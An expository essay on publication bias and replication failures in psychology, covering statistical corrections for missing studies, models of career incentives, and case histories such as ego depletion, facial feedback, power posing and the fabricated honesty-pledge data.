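Rosenthal proposed a check in his 1979 paper, now called the fail-safe number: how many unpublished null studies would have to exist to make the pooled result non-significant? Write each study's result as Z, the estimate divided by its standard error. The pooled Z for k studies is the sum of their Z values divided by √k. Adding N hidden studies that average zero leaves the sum alone and changes the divisor to √(k + N). Setting the pooled value at 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level, gives

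N = (ΣZ)² / 2.706 − k

For ten published studies, each with Z = 2, N is 138. Rosenthal suggested treating a result as safe if N exceeds 5k + 10, which is 60 for ten studies, so this result would pass.

The fail-safe number's weak point is its assumption that the hidden studies average zero. Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988), in *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, objected that this contradicts the bias the number is meant to guard against. If there is no effect and journals publish only the top 5% of results, the rest average about −0.11. At that average, 59 hidden studies are enough to cancel the ten published ones, and the literature no longer passes. The formula also ignores flexible analysis. At the 61% false-positive rate that Simmons and colleagues reached in their simulations, ten successes leave only about six failures to hide, so a fail-safe number of 138 does not show that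 the effect is real.

Analysts use funnel plots to look for signs of missing studies, plotting each study's estimate against its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the average, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one lower corner is empty. The antidepressant trials are a useful test of this method because the number of missing studies is known. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, visual inspection of the funnel plots of the published data did not suggest that smaller trials showed stronger benefits, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. A likely reason is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153. A plot can also be lopsided without publication bias, for instance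 if small trials enrol sicker patients who benefit more.

Selection models estimate publication bias together with the effect. A simple version assumes that every significant result is published and that each non-significant result is published with probability w. The analyst then finds the average effect, the spread of true effects and the value of w that together make the published results most likely. This can work well when there are many studies, including some published non-significant results. It goes wrong when researchers have used flexible analysis to push results over the significance threshold, because the model treats those results as if they came from unbiased analyses. Some later methods, such as z-curve, use a similar idea to estimate how many published results would replicate.

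Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing Meta-analyses and Preregistered Multiple-laboratory Replication Projects*, checked meta-analyses of 15 psychological effects against large replications, each run in several laboratories under a plan fixed in advance. On average, the meta-analytic estimate was almost three times as large as the replication estimate, and the two differed significantly for 12 of the 15 effects. Three correction methods, including a selection model, did not improve the match much.

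Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Puzzling Relationship between Multi-laboratory Replications and Meta-analyses of the Published Literature*, reanalysed those data and argued that the gap remains unexplained. A meta-analysis often combines many procedures and populations, while a replication project repeats one procedure, and some of the other procedures may have larger true effects. This is a good reason not to attribute the threefold difference entirely to publication bias, but the uncorrected average is still not a reliable estimate of what a new study of the same effect is likely to find.

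### How a false claim becomes accepted

Researchers seldom settle a claim with one study. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson et al., 2016) models a field that tests a claim repeatedly until it either accepts the claim as fact or drops it. The readers in the model update their beliefs correctly on each published result but do not know that negative results are less likely to be published.

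Suppose the tests have 60% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and readers start out giving the claim even odds. A published positive result multiplies those odds by 0.60/0.05 = 12, and a published negative result multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Readers accept the claim when they put its probability above 99.9% and reject it when they put it below 0.1%. Three positive results in a row are enough for them to accept it.

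Now let the claim be false, and let a negative result have one-tenth the chance of publication that a positive one has. Only 5% of the tests come out positive, but positives make up 34% of the published ones:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.34

One positive result outweighs nearly three negative ones, so belief in the false claim tends to rise even when there are two negatives for each positive. The equations give the following chances that the field ends up accepting the claim.

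| Publication rate of negative results, relative to positive ones | Chance that the false claim is accepted |
|---|---|
| 100% | less than 0.1% |
| 40% | about 1% |
| 20% | about 21% |
| 10% | about 86% |

The lowest rate is plausible. Nissen and colleagues point out that in the 2008 antidepressant data, negative trials were published as negative at just over a tenth of the rate at which positive trials were published.

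Demanding more evidence does not help at that rate, because each new publication on average moves belief in the wrong direction. Flexible analysis makes the problem worse. If the real false-positive rate is 25% while readers believe it is 5%, a field can accept some false claims even when it publishes every negative result. But in the model the field nearly always accepts true claims, so a biased literature alone does not make an established fact probably false. How many accepted facts are false depends on how many of the claims were false to begin with.

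The model leaves out several things that in practice help keep false claims from being accepted. A field may lose interest in a claim before accepting it, or notice that it conflicts with other findings. Negative results may also become easier to publish once a claim is well known, because they are then surprising. Nissen and colleagues cite research in evolutionary ecology on whether animals with more symmetrical bodies attract more mates. The first papers all reported strong associations, and negative results followed in growing numbers as the idea became established. When Nissen and colleagues added this pattern to the model, acceptance of false claims fell sharply, though not to zero. They limit the model to small facts that rest on a dozen or two studies, which excludes cases such as the link between smoking and cancer.

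### The case for filtering results

Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn argued in *Let's Publish Fewer Papers* (2012) that researchers should publish less, partly because every additional paper makes the useful ones harder to find. Many null results are also worth little individually. If a study has 35% power, a null result lowers a reader's belief in a hypothesis only from 50% to about 41%, and a researcher could reasonably decide that this does not justify months of writing. Five such results together would lower it to about 13%, but readers cannot combine them if they are unpublished.

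*Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* (de Winter and Happee, 2013) reports simulations in which publishing only results that contradict the prevailing view gave a more precise estimate, for a given number of publications, than publishing everything. Nissen and colleagues note that this advantage depends on counting publications rather than experiments, so it assumes that writing papers takes more resources than running experiments. Van Assen and colleagues replied in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing of Statistically Significant Results* (2014).

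In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, McElreath and Smaldino (2015) also found conditions under which selective publication helps. In their model, readers judge a hypothesis by its tally, the number of published positive results minus the number of negative ones. Nissen and colleagues objected that the tally discards information. If false positives are rare and false negatives common, three positives and four negatives are strong evidence for a hypothesis, and a single negative is mild evidence against it, but both give a tally of −1. Hiding some negative results can improve the conclusions of readers who rely on the tally, but so would teaching them to count positive and negative results separately.

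The clutter argument still holds despite these objections, but it supports filtering studies by the quality of their question and design, which does not bias the results that get published. Another defence is that a wrong result does little damage if nobody uses it. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* treats acceptance into a field's received wisdom as the step that matters most, and cites the old belief that stress causes ulcers as a false claim that got that far. This makes obscure false positives less worrying, but it is less reassuring about missing null results, which a field needs when it decides what to accept.

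The bias is also smaller in some areas of research than the antidepressant trials and the psychology journals suggest. Turner and colleagues found less of it in trials of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety. In *Meta-assessment of Bias in Science*, Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017) looked for signs of bias in a large random sample of meta-analyses from all disciplines. The signs varied widely between fields and were modest overall, although small, early and highly cited studies consistently tended to overestimate effects, as they did in early gene studies. Their method has the same limitation as the funnel plot, because it relies mostly on differences among the studies that analysts could find. Their estimate could be about right for many fields but much too low for one in which the missing studies are as large as the published ones.

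## Rewards for publishing and the neglect of checking

Psychologists kept running weak studies for half a century after Cohen measured how weak they were. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue that competition for jobs is enough to explain this, even if every researcher is honest. A laboratory whose methods yield many papers places more of its students in good jobs, and the students take those methods with them. Other researchers imitate whoever seems to be doing well, so methods that produce many papers spread whether or not the papers are right.

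### A model of competing laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories testing hypotheses of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power, W, which here means its chance of detecting a real effect by any means, including flexible analysis. It also has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for everything that keeps false positives down without losing true ones, such as better data. Effort takes time, so careful laboratories start fewer studies:

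false-positive rate = W / [1 + (1 − W)e]

chance of starting a study in each time step = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e)

All the laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives the usual 5% false-positive rate. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. These rules are enough to calculate what a laboratory would publish in 100 time steps at different levels of effort.

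| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | True findings published | False findings published | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers, and nearly all the extra papers report false findings.

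At the end of each time step in Smaldino and McElreath's model, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes, and the one with the most credit among another random ten founds a successor. The successor inherits its parent's methods, with occasional small random changes. When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and let effort vary in this way, effort fell and the false-discovery rate rose. No laboratory decides to be less careful, but new ones that happen to be less careful leave more successors.

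Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, on terms that ought to favour careful work. Journals published every replication, which earned half the credit of a new finding. If another team confirmed a laboratory's finding, the original laboratory gained a little extra credit, but if the replication failed, it lost as much credit as 100 new findings would earn. Effort still fell. When half of all studies were replications, it fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

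To find out why, they ran a simpler version in which laboratories were either careful or careless and did not found successors. With enough replication, the careful laboratories could score higher on average. But the highest scores went to careless laboratories that happened to avoid a failed replication. In the full model, only the top scorer in each group of ten founds a successor.

The penalty may also affect fewer laboratories than it seems to. Replicators choose at random from up to a million past papers. A hundred laboratories can publish at most 100 papers per step, so a literature of a million papers spans at least 10,000 steps, while the average laboratory lasts about 100 steps. Most replications would then test the work of laboratories that had already closed. The model is therefore a stronger argument against slow, random checking than against checking in general.

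Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt Smaldino and McElreath's model from its written description and found a coding error. The original program had ignored laboratories' replication rates in the runs where those rates were supposed to evolve. Smaldino and McElreath had reported that replication rose slowly to about 8% of studies. In the corrected version, it rose to nearly 100% and then fell again. Laboratories favored replications because journals accepted all of them, but did them carelessly. Once effort was low enough, careless new research brought greater rewards than replication. The original paper's main conclusion still held. Kohrt and colleagues doubted that an ordinary code review would have caught the error.

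### The sample size that maximises a career

Nobody in that model plans ahead, whereas *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) calculates the best strategy for a researcher who wants only a successful career. This researcher divides a fixed budget between exploring new ideas and confirming earlier findings, and chooses a sample size for the exploratory studies. Journals publish exploratory studies only if their results are statistically significant. Each additional paper helps the researcher's career less than the one before, but novel findings earn a bonus.

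For realistic effect sizes, researchers who are rewarded for publishing do best by spending most of their budget on exploratory studies with 10% to 40% statistical power. About half of the resulting papers reach the wrong conclusion.

A simplified example shows why researchers benefit from running small studies. Suppose a researcher can test 7,000 people, one in five of her hypotheses is true, and real effects have a d of 0.3. With 175 people in each of two groups, she can run 20 studies at 80% power and expect about four significant results, of which roughly one is false. With 20 people per group, she can run 175 studies at about 15% power and expect about 12 significant results, of which seven are false. The small studies detect more real effects (five against three), but they greatly overestimate the size of those effects, and a reader cannot tell the real results from the false ones.

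Higginson and Munafò's model also assumes that each study takes resources to set up and that journals prefer larger samples. Both assumptions keep the sample size that is best for a researcher's career from shrinking further. Higginson and Munafò calculated that this size would quadruple if false positives did not help a researcher's career.

They also changed the rewards so that employers gave less weight to novelty and counted more of a researcher's papers. Researchers then did much more confirmatory work, but the statistical power of their exploratory studies hardly rose. Journals could raise that power by requiring larger samples, although very strict requirements left few new findings to publish.

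Both models assume that careers depend on publications, and some evidence supports this. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures showing that evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Part of that rise may reflect longer author lists. According to *Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance*, the best predictor of academic success is the number of first-author papers, followed by the prestige of the journals.

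### How rarely researchers repeated each other's work

Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched the 100 psychology journals with the highest citation rates, going back to 1900. About 1.6% of the articles used the term "replication". They read 500 of these and found that 68% actually reported a replication, which gives an overall rate of 1.07%.

According to *Psychology, replication & beyond*, only 18% of those replications were direct, meaning they followed the original method as closely as possible. Direct replications therefore made up about one article in 500. The rest were conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different method. Because researchers can blame a failure on the change of method, a conceptual replication can support a finding much more easily than it can undermine one.

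The 1% figure is probably too low if one counts every kind of replication. A later paper, *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging*, sampled 1,224 articles from before 2012 without first searching for a keyword. Nearly 20% of them used the term "replication" for one of their aims, for a method they had repeated or for an earlier finding they had re-examined. Database searches miss most such articles because databases hold little of each article's text. But this standard is much looser than counting only articles devoted to repeating somebody else's study.

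Later counts depend just as much on the definition of a replication. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)*, Hardwicke and colleagues classed 10 of 188 articles (5%) as replications. *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models* cites a count of 0.2% among 84,834 psychology articles. In education research the rate was 0.13%, and the original teams had carried out nearly half of the replications, Inside Higher Ed reported. Their involvement matters because Makel and colleagues found that replications in psychology succeeded less often when they shared no author with the original study.

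Researchers had little reason to replicate published findings. In one survey, almost three-quarters of social science editors preferred new findings to replications. The Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, which had published Bem's precognition experiments, for years refused to print failed replications of its own papers. Ritchie and colleagues, who repeated one of those experiments, wrote in The Psychologist that exact replication is "hardly the most glamorous way to spend your time as a scientist".

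Funders seldom paid for replications, according to *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)*, though the Dutch national funder had started a programme for them. A hiring committee that counted papers or looked for prestigious journals would give a replication little credit. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* criticises thesis examiners for being more impressed by 10 to 20 small studies than by a few good ones.

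Journals have become somewhat more open to replications. Of 183 editors who took a clear position in *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review*, 86% supported or allowed direct replications, but many wanted something new alongside them. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* reports that, among 51 social psychology journals, the share with guidelines welcoming replications rose from 12% in 2015 to 25% in 2022. Most of the other journals' guidelines did not mention replications.

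### Researchers could often tell which findings would fail

Before four large replication projects announced their results, other researchers forecast them, first in a survey and then in a prediction market. Each contract in the market paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it did not, and the organisers later exchanged the tokens for money. A trader who thought a finding had a 60% chance of replicating would buy its contract at 0.40 and sell it at 0.80, so the final price can serve as the group's estimate of the probability.

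*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts for 103 findings and counted a forecast above 50% as a prediction that the finding would replicate. The table also gives the accuracy of a blanket guess, which is predicting that every finding in the project would replicate, or that none would, whichever turned out more accurate.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct | Blanket guess |
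|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (forecasts by Dreber and colleagues, 2015) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 62% |
| Experimental economics (2016) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2, psychology | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The forecasters did best on the experiments from *Nature* and *Science* that Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated with large samples in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. In economics, making the same guess for every study would have done as well as the market, and in the first psychology project it would have beaten the survey. Forecasters were also too optimistic, as the average market price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate.

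These results do not prove that reviewers knew a paper was weak when they approved it. The first markets opened in November 2012, when researchers already had reason to be suspicious. The organisers recruited partly through blogs and Twitter, which may have attracted people who followed the controversy. Forecasters could also see the plans for the replications. Still, much of the useful information was in the original papers. For example, Gordon and colleagues found that the original p-value was related to whether a finding replicated.

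These markets let researchers earn money by being right about other people's findings. Ordinarily, a researcher who doubted a paper would have had to spend months repeating it, for a result that many journals did not want. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed betting on scientific claims in his paper "Could gambling save science?", well before anyone used markets to forecast replications. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024) used traders' forecasts to choose which experiments a team would repeat. Psychologists still doubt their own literature. In a Clearer Thinking survey, described in *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals*, experts expected only 55% of recent studies in those journals to replicate.

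### Are incentives the main cause?

The models show that rewards for publishing could produce bad methods, but not that they did. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* points out that it remains unclear how far such strategies affect what researchers actually do. Smaldino and McElreath built their model partly because they considered the historical evidence insufficient. They had collected 44 reviews of statistical power covering 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no trend over time. That fits their claim that bad methods persist, but the model predicts that methods get worse. Either power in psychology had already fallen as low as it would go by 1960, or something else was holding it steady.

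Ignorance is an obvious alternative explanation. Many researchers sincerely believed that 20 people per group was enough, or that testing the data repeatedly as they came in was harmless. Smaldino and McElreath accept that honest misunderstanding played a part, but they note that the common misunderstandings tend to make positive results more likely. If researchers were simply bad at statistics, we would expect more mistakes that reduced their chances of publishing. Selection would explain the imbalance, because people who made such mistakes would be less likely to get jobs and teach others. It seems to me that selection does explain why the errors lasted, but this does not mean that incentives created them.

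Weak theory also contributes to false findings, and better incentives would not cure it. If researchers pick hypotheses almost at random, few will be true. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, where one in ten hypotheses is true, 36% of the findings published by careful laboratories are false. If half the hypotheses were true, even careless laboratories with a 20% false-positive rate would do better, because only 20% of their published findings would be false. A field with good theories and sloppy methods could therefore have a more reliable literature than a careful field with poor theories.

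Incentives alone also don't easily explain why replication rates differ between fields with similar career rewards. In the 2015 psychology project, replications in social psychology were less than half as likely to reach significance as those in cognitive psychology, according to The Psychologist, although researchers in both areas compete for jobs in the same departments. Effects shrank by about the same proportion in both areas, but the original effects were larger in cognitive psychology, so more of them stayed significant. Cognitive psychologists' better record may be due more to what they study than to how carefully they work.

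Genetics and particle physics are stronger counterexamples. Higginson and Munafò note that geneticists now routinely use very large samples and strict significance thresholds, partly because they test so many variants at once, and that particle physicists require a "5 sigma" result before they claim a discovery. Researchers in both fields still need publications to get jobs, but they cannot publish by running many small studies, because their colleagues no longer accept the results.

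## How long famous psychology findings lasted before they failed

For decades, psychologists accepted results from experiments on a few dozen students, and some of those results became famous. The table covers seven of them, with a median of 16 years between publication and a serious failed test. This median doesn't generalize to psychology as a whole, because these seven are well known partly for having failed. The citation counts are approximate because databases count citations differently.

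| Finding | Published | First serious failed test | Years between | Citations by then | What exposed the problem | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford prison experiment: students turn cruel when made guards | 1973 | 2006 | 33 | Hundreds | A second mock prison, then the archives | Still widely taught, but weak evidence for its claim |
| Facial feedback: a pen between the teeth makes cartoons funnier | 1988 | 2016 | 28 | Over 1,000 | A test by 17 teams | Pen effect doubtful, but posing a smile slightly raises happiness |
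| Ego depletion: using self-control leaves less for the next task | 1998 | 2016 | 18 | About 3,000 | A test by 23 laboratories | Close to zero for short tasks, though defenders disagree |
| Slow walking after words about old age | 1996 | 2012 | 16 | About 2,000 | A repeat with automatic timing | No reliable evidence for it |
| Thinking about professors raises quiz scores | 1998 | 2013 | 15 | Hundreds | Nine failed experiments, then 23 laboratories | About zero |
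| Signing an honesty pledge at the top of a form reduces lying | 2012 | 2020 | 8 | Hundreds | The original authors' own repeats, then the raw data | Retracted in 2021 |
| Power posing changes hormones and risk-taking | 2010 | 2015 | 5 | Hundreds | A repeat with nearly five times the sample | People may feel more powerful, but the hormone claim has failed |

*Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996) reported that reading words associated with old age made people walk more slowly. The researchers asked 30 students to unscramble sentences, then secretly timed them walking down a corridor. Students whose sentences contained words such as "Florida" and "wrinkle" took about a second longer than the others, and a second group of 30 gave nearly the same result. Sixteen years later, Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 people and infrared sensors, and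 the words made no difference (*Behavioral Priming*, 2012). They then told some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. People who had read the old-age words walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected it. Bargh replied that his own experimenters had not known who had read which words, so their expectations may not explain the 1996 result.

Power posing failed fastest, after five years. *Power Posing* (Carney, Cuddy and Yap, 2010) reported that, among 42 people, holding an expansive posture for two minutes rather than a hunched one raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people more willing to gamble. *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing* (Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues, 2015) tested 200 people and found that expansive postures made them feel more powerful but had no effect on hormones or gambling. A year later, Carney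 announced that she no longer believed in the effect. She recalled that the team had tested about 25 people, looked at the result, and then added 10, seven and five more, checking as they went. She said this practice, the optional stopping that Simmons and colleagues had simulated, had not seemed wrong at the time.

The Stanford prison experiment is harder to retest, for ethical reasons. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo's team randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners in a university basement, and stopped after six days because the guards had become cruel. The team concluded that the role itself had made them so. *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (Reicher and Haslam, 2006) described a second mock prison, filmed with the BBC, in which the guards never took to the role and the prisoners overthrew them. That study differed from the first in too many ways to refute it on its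 own. Thibault Le Texier found more damaging evidence in Zimbardo's own archive. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), he used its recordings and notes to show that the staff had coached the guards and pressed a reluctant one to be tougher. If so, the guards may have been cruel because the experimenters wanted them to be.

### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource and tires with use, like a muscle. *Ego Depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998) introduced it with an experiment on 67 hungry students. One group had to eat radishes and leave the chocolates alone, another could eat the chocolates, and a third got no food. All three groups then worked on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about eight minutes and the others after about 20. The researchers concluded that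 resisting the chocolates had used up a resource the students needed for the puzzles.

Other researchers found the same pattern with many other pairs of tasks. By 2010 Martin Hagger and his co-authors had pooled 198 tests from 83 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.62. As *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* recounts, a reanalysis that allowed for publication bias found no effect meaningfully different from zero. A new meta-analysis that included unpublished studies reached much the same conclusion for every kind of outcome except standardised test scores. But methods for correcting such bias are unreliable, so researchers needed new data to settle the question.

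The first preregistered tests of ego depletion came out in 2016. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) used one of the most popular depletion tasks and found no effect. Hagger then coordinated a much larger test, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), in which 23 laboratories ran one standard procedure on 2,141 people. The effect was d = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15).

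Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, replied that the procedure had never tested the theory. In the usual task, people first cross out every "e" on a page until it becomes a habit, then have to resist it when the rules get more complicated. The 2016 version skipped the first step, so participants had no habit to resist and found the task frustrating but not tiring. Baumeister had proposed several established procedures, but the project accepted only computer tasks that did not depend on language or culture. He and Vohs admitted that they had approved the substitute, partly because objecting might have looked like a lack of confidence in the effect.

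This objection has some merit. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, made the same point about the missing habit. Inzlicht, in *Updating beliefs*, called the defence ad hoc but had some sympathy for it, because under the theory a less effortful first task should cause less depletion. Baumeister and Vohs also argued that a single failure could not outweigh two decades of successes, but they accepted that the burden of proof had shifted to them and promised to run their own preregistered test with established procedures.

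Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) reported the promised study in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. They asked specialists in ego depletion to nominate tasks and the participating laboratories to rate them. Thirty-six laboratories then tested 3,531 people. Twenty used the letter-crossing task with the habit step restored, then gave people drawing puzzles, most of them impossible to solve. The other 16 asked people to describe a recent trip, with or without a ban on the letters "a" and "n", and then to answer questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has. The lead authors received the data only after independent analysts had run the main tests.

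The overall depletion effect was d = 0.06 (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.14). In their 2016 reply, Baumeister and Vohs had singled out the writing task as one that depletes people, because it goes against a lifelong habit of using every letter. Participants found it far more effortful than ordinary writing (d = 3.09), but it changed their scores on the questions by only 0.01. On the puzzles, people in the depletion group quit about 27 seconds sooner, after more than 16 minutes of work.

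Defenders can still point out that the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant when the analysis included the 30% of participants removed under exclusion rules the team had fixed in advance. The effect was also larger among people who said the first task had tired them. But these analyses were exploratory, and even an effect of 0.08 would be very hard to study, because a researcher would need about 2,450 people in each of two groups for 80% power. The radish experiment had about 20 per group. By this report's definition, the original result is a false finding whether the true effect is 0.08 or zero.

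Researchers still disagree about ego depletion. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argued that the 36-laboratory test did not settle the question. Baumeister and others wrote in *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) that the theory's replicability "has now been well established", and credited longer and stronger tasks that ensure people are tired. They may be right that long, exhausting work impairs self-control, but that is a narrower claim than the one the 1998 experiments made famous, that a few minutes of restraint are enough.

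### Smiling with a pen

The facial feedback hypothesis is that facial expressions influence emotions as well as display them, so smiling should make people feel happier. Early tests told people to smile, and participants may have reported feeling happy because they guessed what the experimenter wanted. In *Inhibiting and Facilitating Conditions of the Human Smile* (1988), Strack, Martin and Stepper avoided this by asking people to rate cartoons while holding a pen in the mouth. One group held it between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, and another held it with their lips, which prevents one. On a ten-point scale, the teeth group rated the cartoons 0.82 points funnier than the lips group did. Since participants presumably did not know they were smiling, psychologists took this as evidence that facial expressions can affect feelings without a person's awareness.

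In 2016, 17 teams repeated the pen experiment with almost 1,900 people and found a difference of 0.03 points. Fritz Strack objected that these teams had filmed their participants, on the advice of an expert reviewer, whereas he had not. He argued that a camera makes people self-conscious and interferes with their feelings. The replicators said they had refuted only that experiment, not the broader hypothesis.

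Believers, sceptics and undecided researchers, including Strack, then designed a test together. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) reported data from 3,878 people in 19 countries. Participants posed a happy and a neutral face for five seconds each and rated their happiness on a seven-point scale. One group copied actors' expressions from photographs, another followed instructions to move particular face muscles, and a third used the pen. The researchers did not film participants, and told them the experiment was about movement and mental arithmetic. The main analysis included only the 1,504 people who passed several checks and showed no sign of having guessed the experiment's real purpose.

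| Task | Extra happiness after the happy pose | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a photograph | 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.61 |
| Moving particular muscles | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.56 |
| Holding a pen | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |

The first two effects are small but fairly convincing. Across the three tasks, a posed smile raised happiness by about as much as looking at mildly pleasant pictures did. To check whether the neutral pose had merely bored people, Coles and his team also compared the smiles with filler tasks such as tapping a leg. People in the first two groups still felt happier after smiling, but those in the pen group did not.

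When the team included all participants, holding the pen raised happiness by 0.14 points, which was statistically significant. But the effect of smiling was larger among people who had guessed the hypothesis, so some of that 0.14 may come from participants giving the expected answer, a problem the pen was supposed to remove. The 2022 result therefore supports the older and simpler idea that smiling on purpose makes people a little happier. It gives little support to the finding that made the 1988 experiment famous, that smiling makes people happier even when they don't know they are doing it.

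### What kept these findings alive

Most replications in psychology were conceptual, which can support a finding more easily than undermine it. The 1998 ego-depletion paper already took this approach. After the radish experiment, it reported experiments in which people made a choice or suppressed their emotions, and none simply repeated an earlier one. Successes with such different tasks made the theory appear to hold across many situations, while failures could go unpublished.

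Only one of the 36 laboratories in the 2021 test found a statistically significant depletion effect (d = 0.54), which is about what chance would produce if there were no effect. If the laboratories had worked separately and published only significant results that supported the theory, readers would have found one study, with an effect close to the 0.62 of the 2010 meta-analysis. That meta-analysis gave the theory its most authoritative support, but selective publication had probably shaped the literature it averaged.

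When a direct replication failed, defenders often appealed to a hidden moderator, an unrecognised condition that the effect needs and the replication lacked. Such conditions can exist, and facial feedback does depend on the task, although Coles and colleagues had predicted that it would work about equally well with all three tasks. But anyone can propose a moderator after seeing a failure, and the theory may not limit the choice. Vohs and colleagues noted that accounts of ego depletion generally do not specify whether the effect depends on which tasks are used, so a defender can call almost any task the wrong one.

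A moderator becomes useful when somebody names it in advance and tests it, and several of those proposed for these findings have done badly:

- **Cameras.** The pen did not clearly work in 2022 without filming. An earlier meta-analysis of 286 effects had also found facial feedback whether or not the researchers filmed people.
- **Beliefs about willpower.** A 2010 experiment on 60 people suggested that only those who think willpower is limited become depleted. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, described its statistical evidence as shaky, and the 36-laboratory test found no such pattern.
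- **Differences between laboratories.** If local conditions decided whether people became depleted, the 36 results should have varied more than chance allows. Almost all of the variation was no more than chance would produce.

Fatigue has been a more consistent predictor, since people who felt more tired showed more depletion in both the 2016 and the 2021 data. But people were not randomly assigned to feel tired, so those who tire easily may do worse on the second task for other reasons, such as disliking the whole session.

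Textbooks also protected the findings, because students learned them as facts long before they could judge the evidence. Griggs (2014), in *Coverage of the Stanford Prison Experiment in Introductory Psychology Textbooks*, found that most of the textbooks he examined covered the experiment, usually with little or no criticism. A graduate student who later failed to reproduce a textbook effect would have had good reason to suspect her own technique first. Few people tried to repeat the original experiments closely. The pen experiment needed little more than pens and cartoons, but no large team repeated it for 28 years.

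### The honesty pledge and fabricated data

Someone fabricated the data behind the honesty-pledge finding. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported two laboratory experiments and a large field study with a car insurer. In the field study, about 13,500 policyholders stated their current mileage and signed a declaration that it was true, either at the top or the bottom of the form. Drivers have a reason to understate their mileage because a higher figure can raise their premium. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more, apparently because the signature had reminded them to be honest.

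Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, reported six failed tests, the largest with 1,235 people. The team included all five original authors. While preparing the paper, the team noticed that the two groups of drivers in the original insurance data had very different mileages before they signed anything, which random assignment should have prevented. They published that data along with the new results.

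Other researchers could now examine the file, and an anonymous team found signs of fraud. In 2021 Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who had shown in 2011 how flexible analysis produces false positives, published the team's findings on their blog Data Colada as *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty*. Every annual distance up to 50,000 miles was about equally common in the file, and nobody had driven farther, whereas most people drive moderate distances and a few drive very far. The second set of readings showed no rounding, although people often round the mileage they write down. About half the rows were in a different font and seemed to be copies of the others with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added.

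The authors agreed that the data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper. Dan Ariely, the author who had obtained the file from the insurer, denied fabricating anything. The insurer later said the published data did not match what it had supplied. In 2023 the same bloggers reported signs of tampering in one of the paper's laboratory experiments, which another author, Francesca Gino, had run. A Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the accusations.

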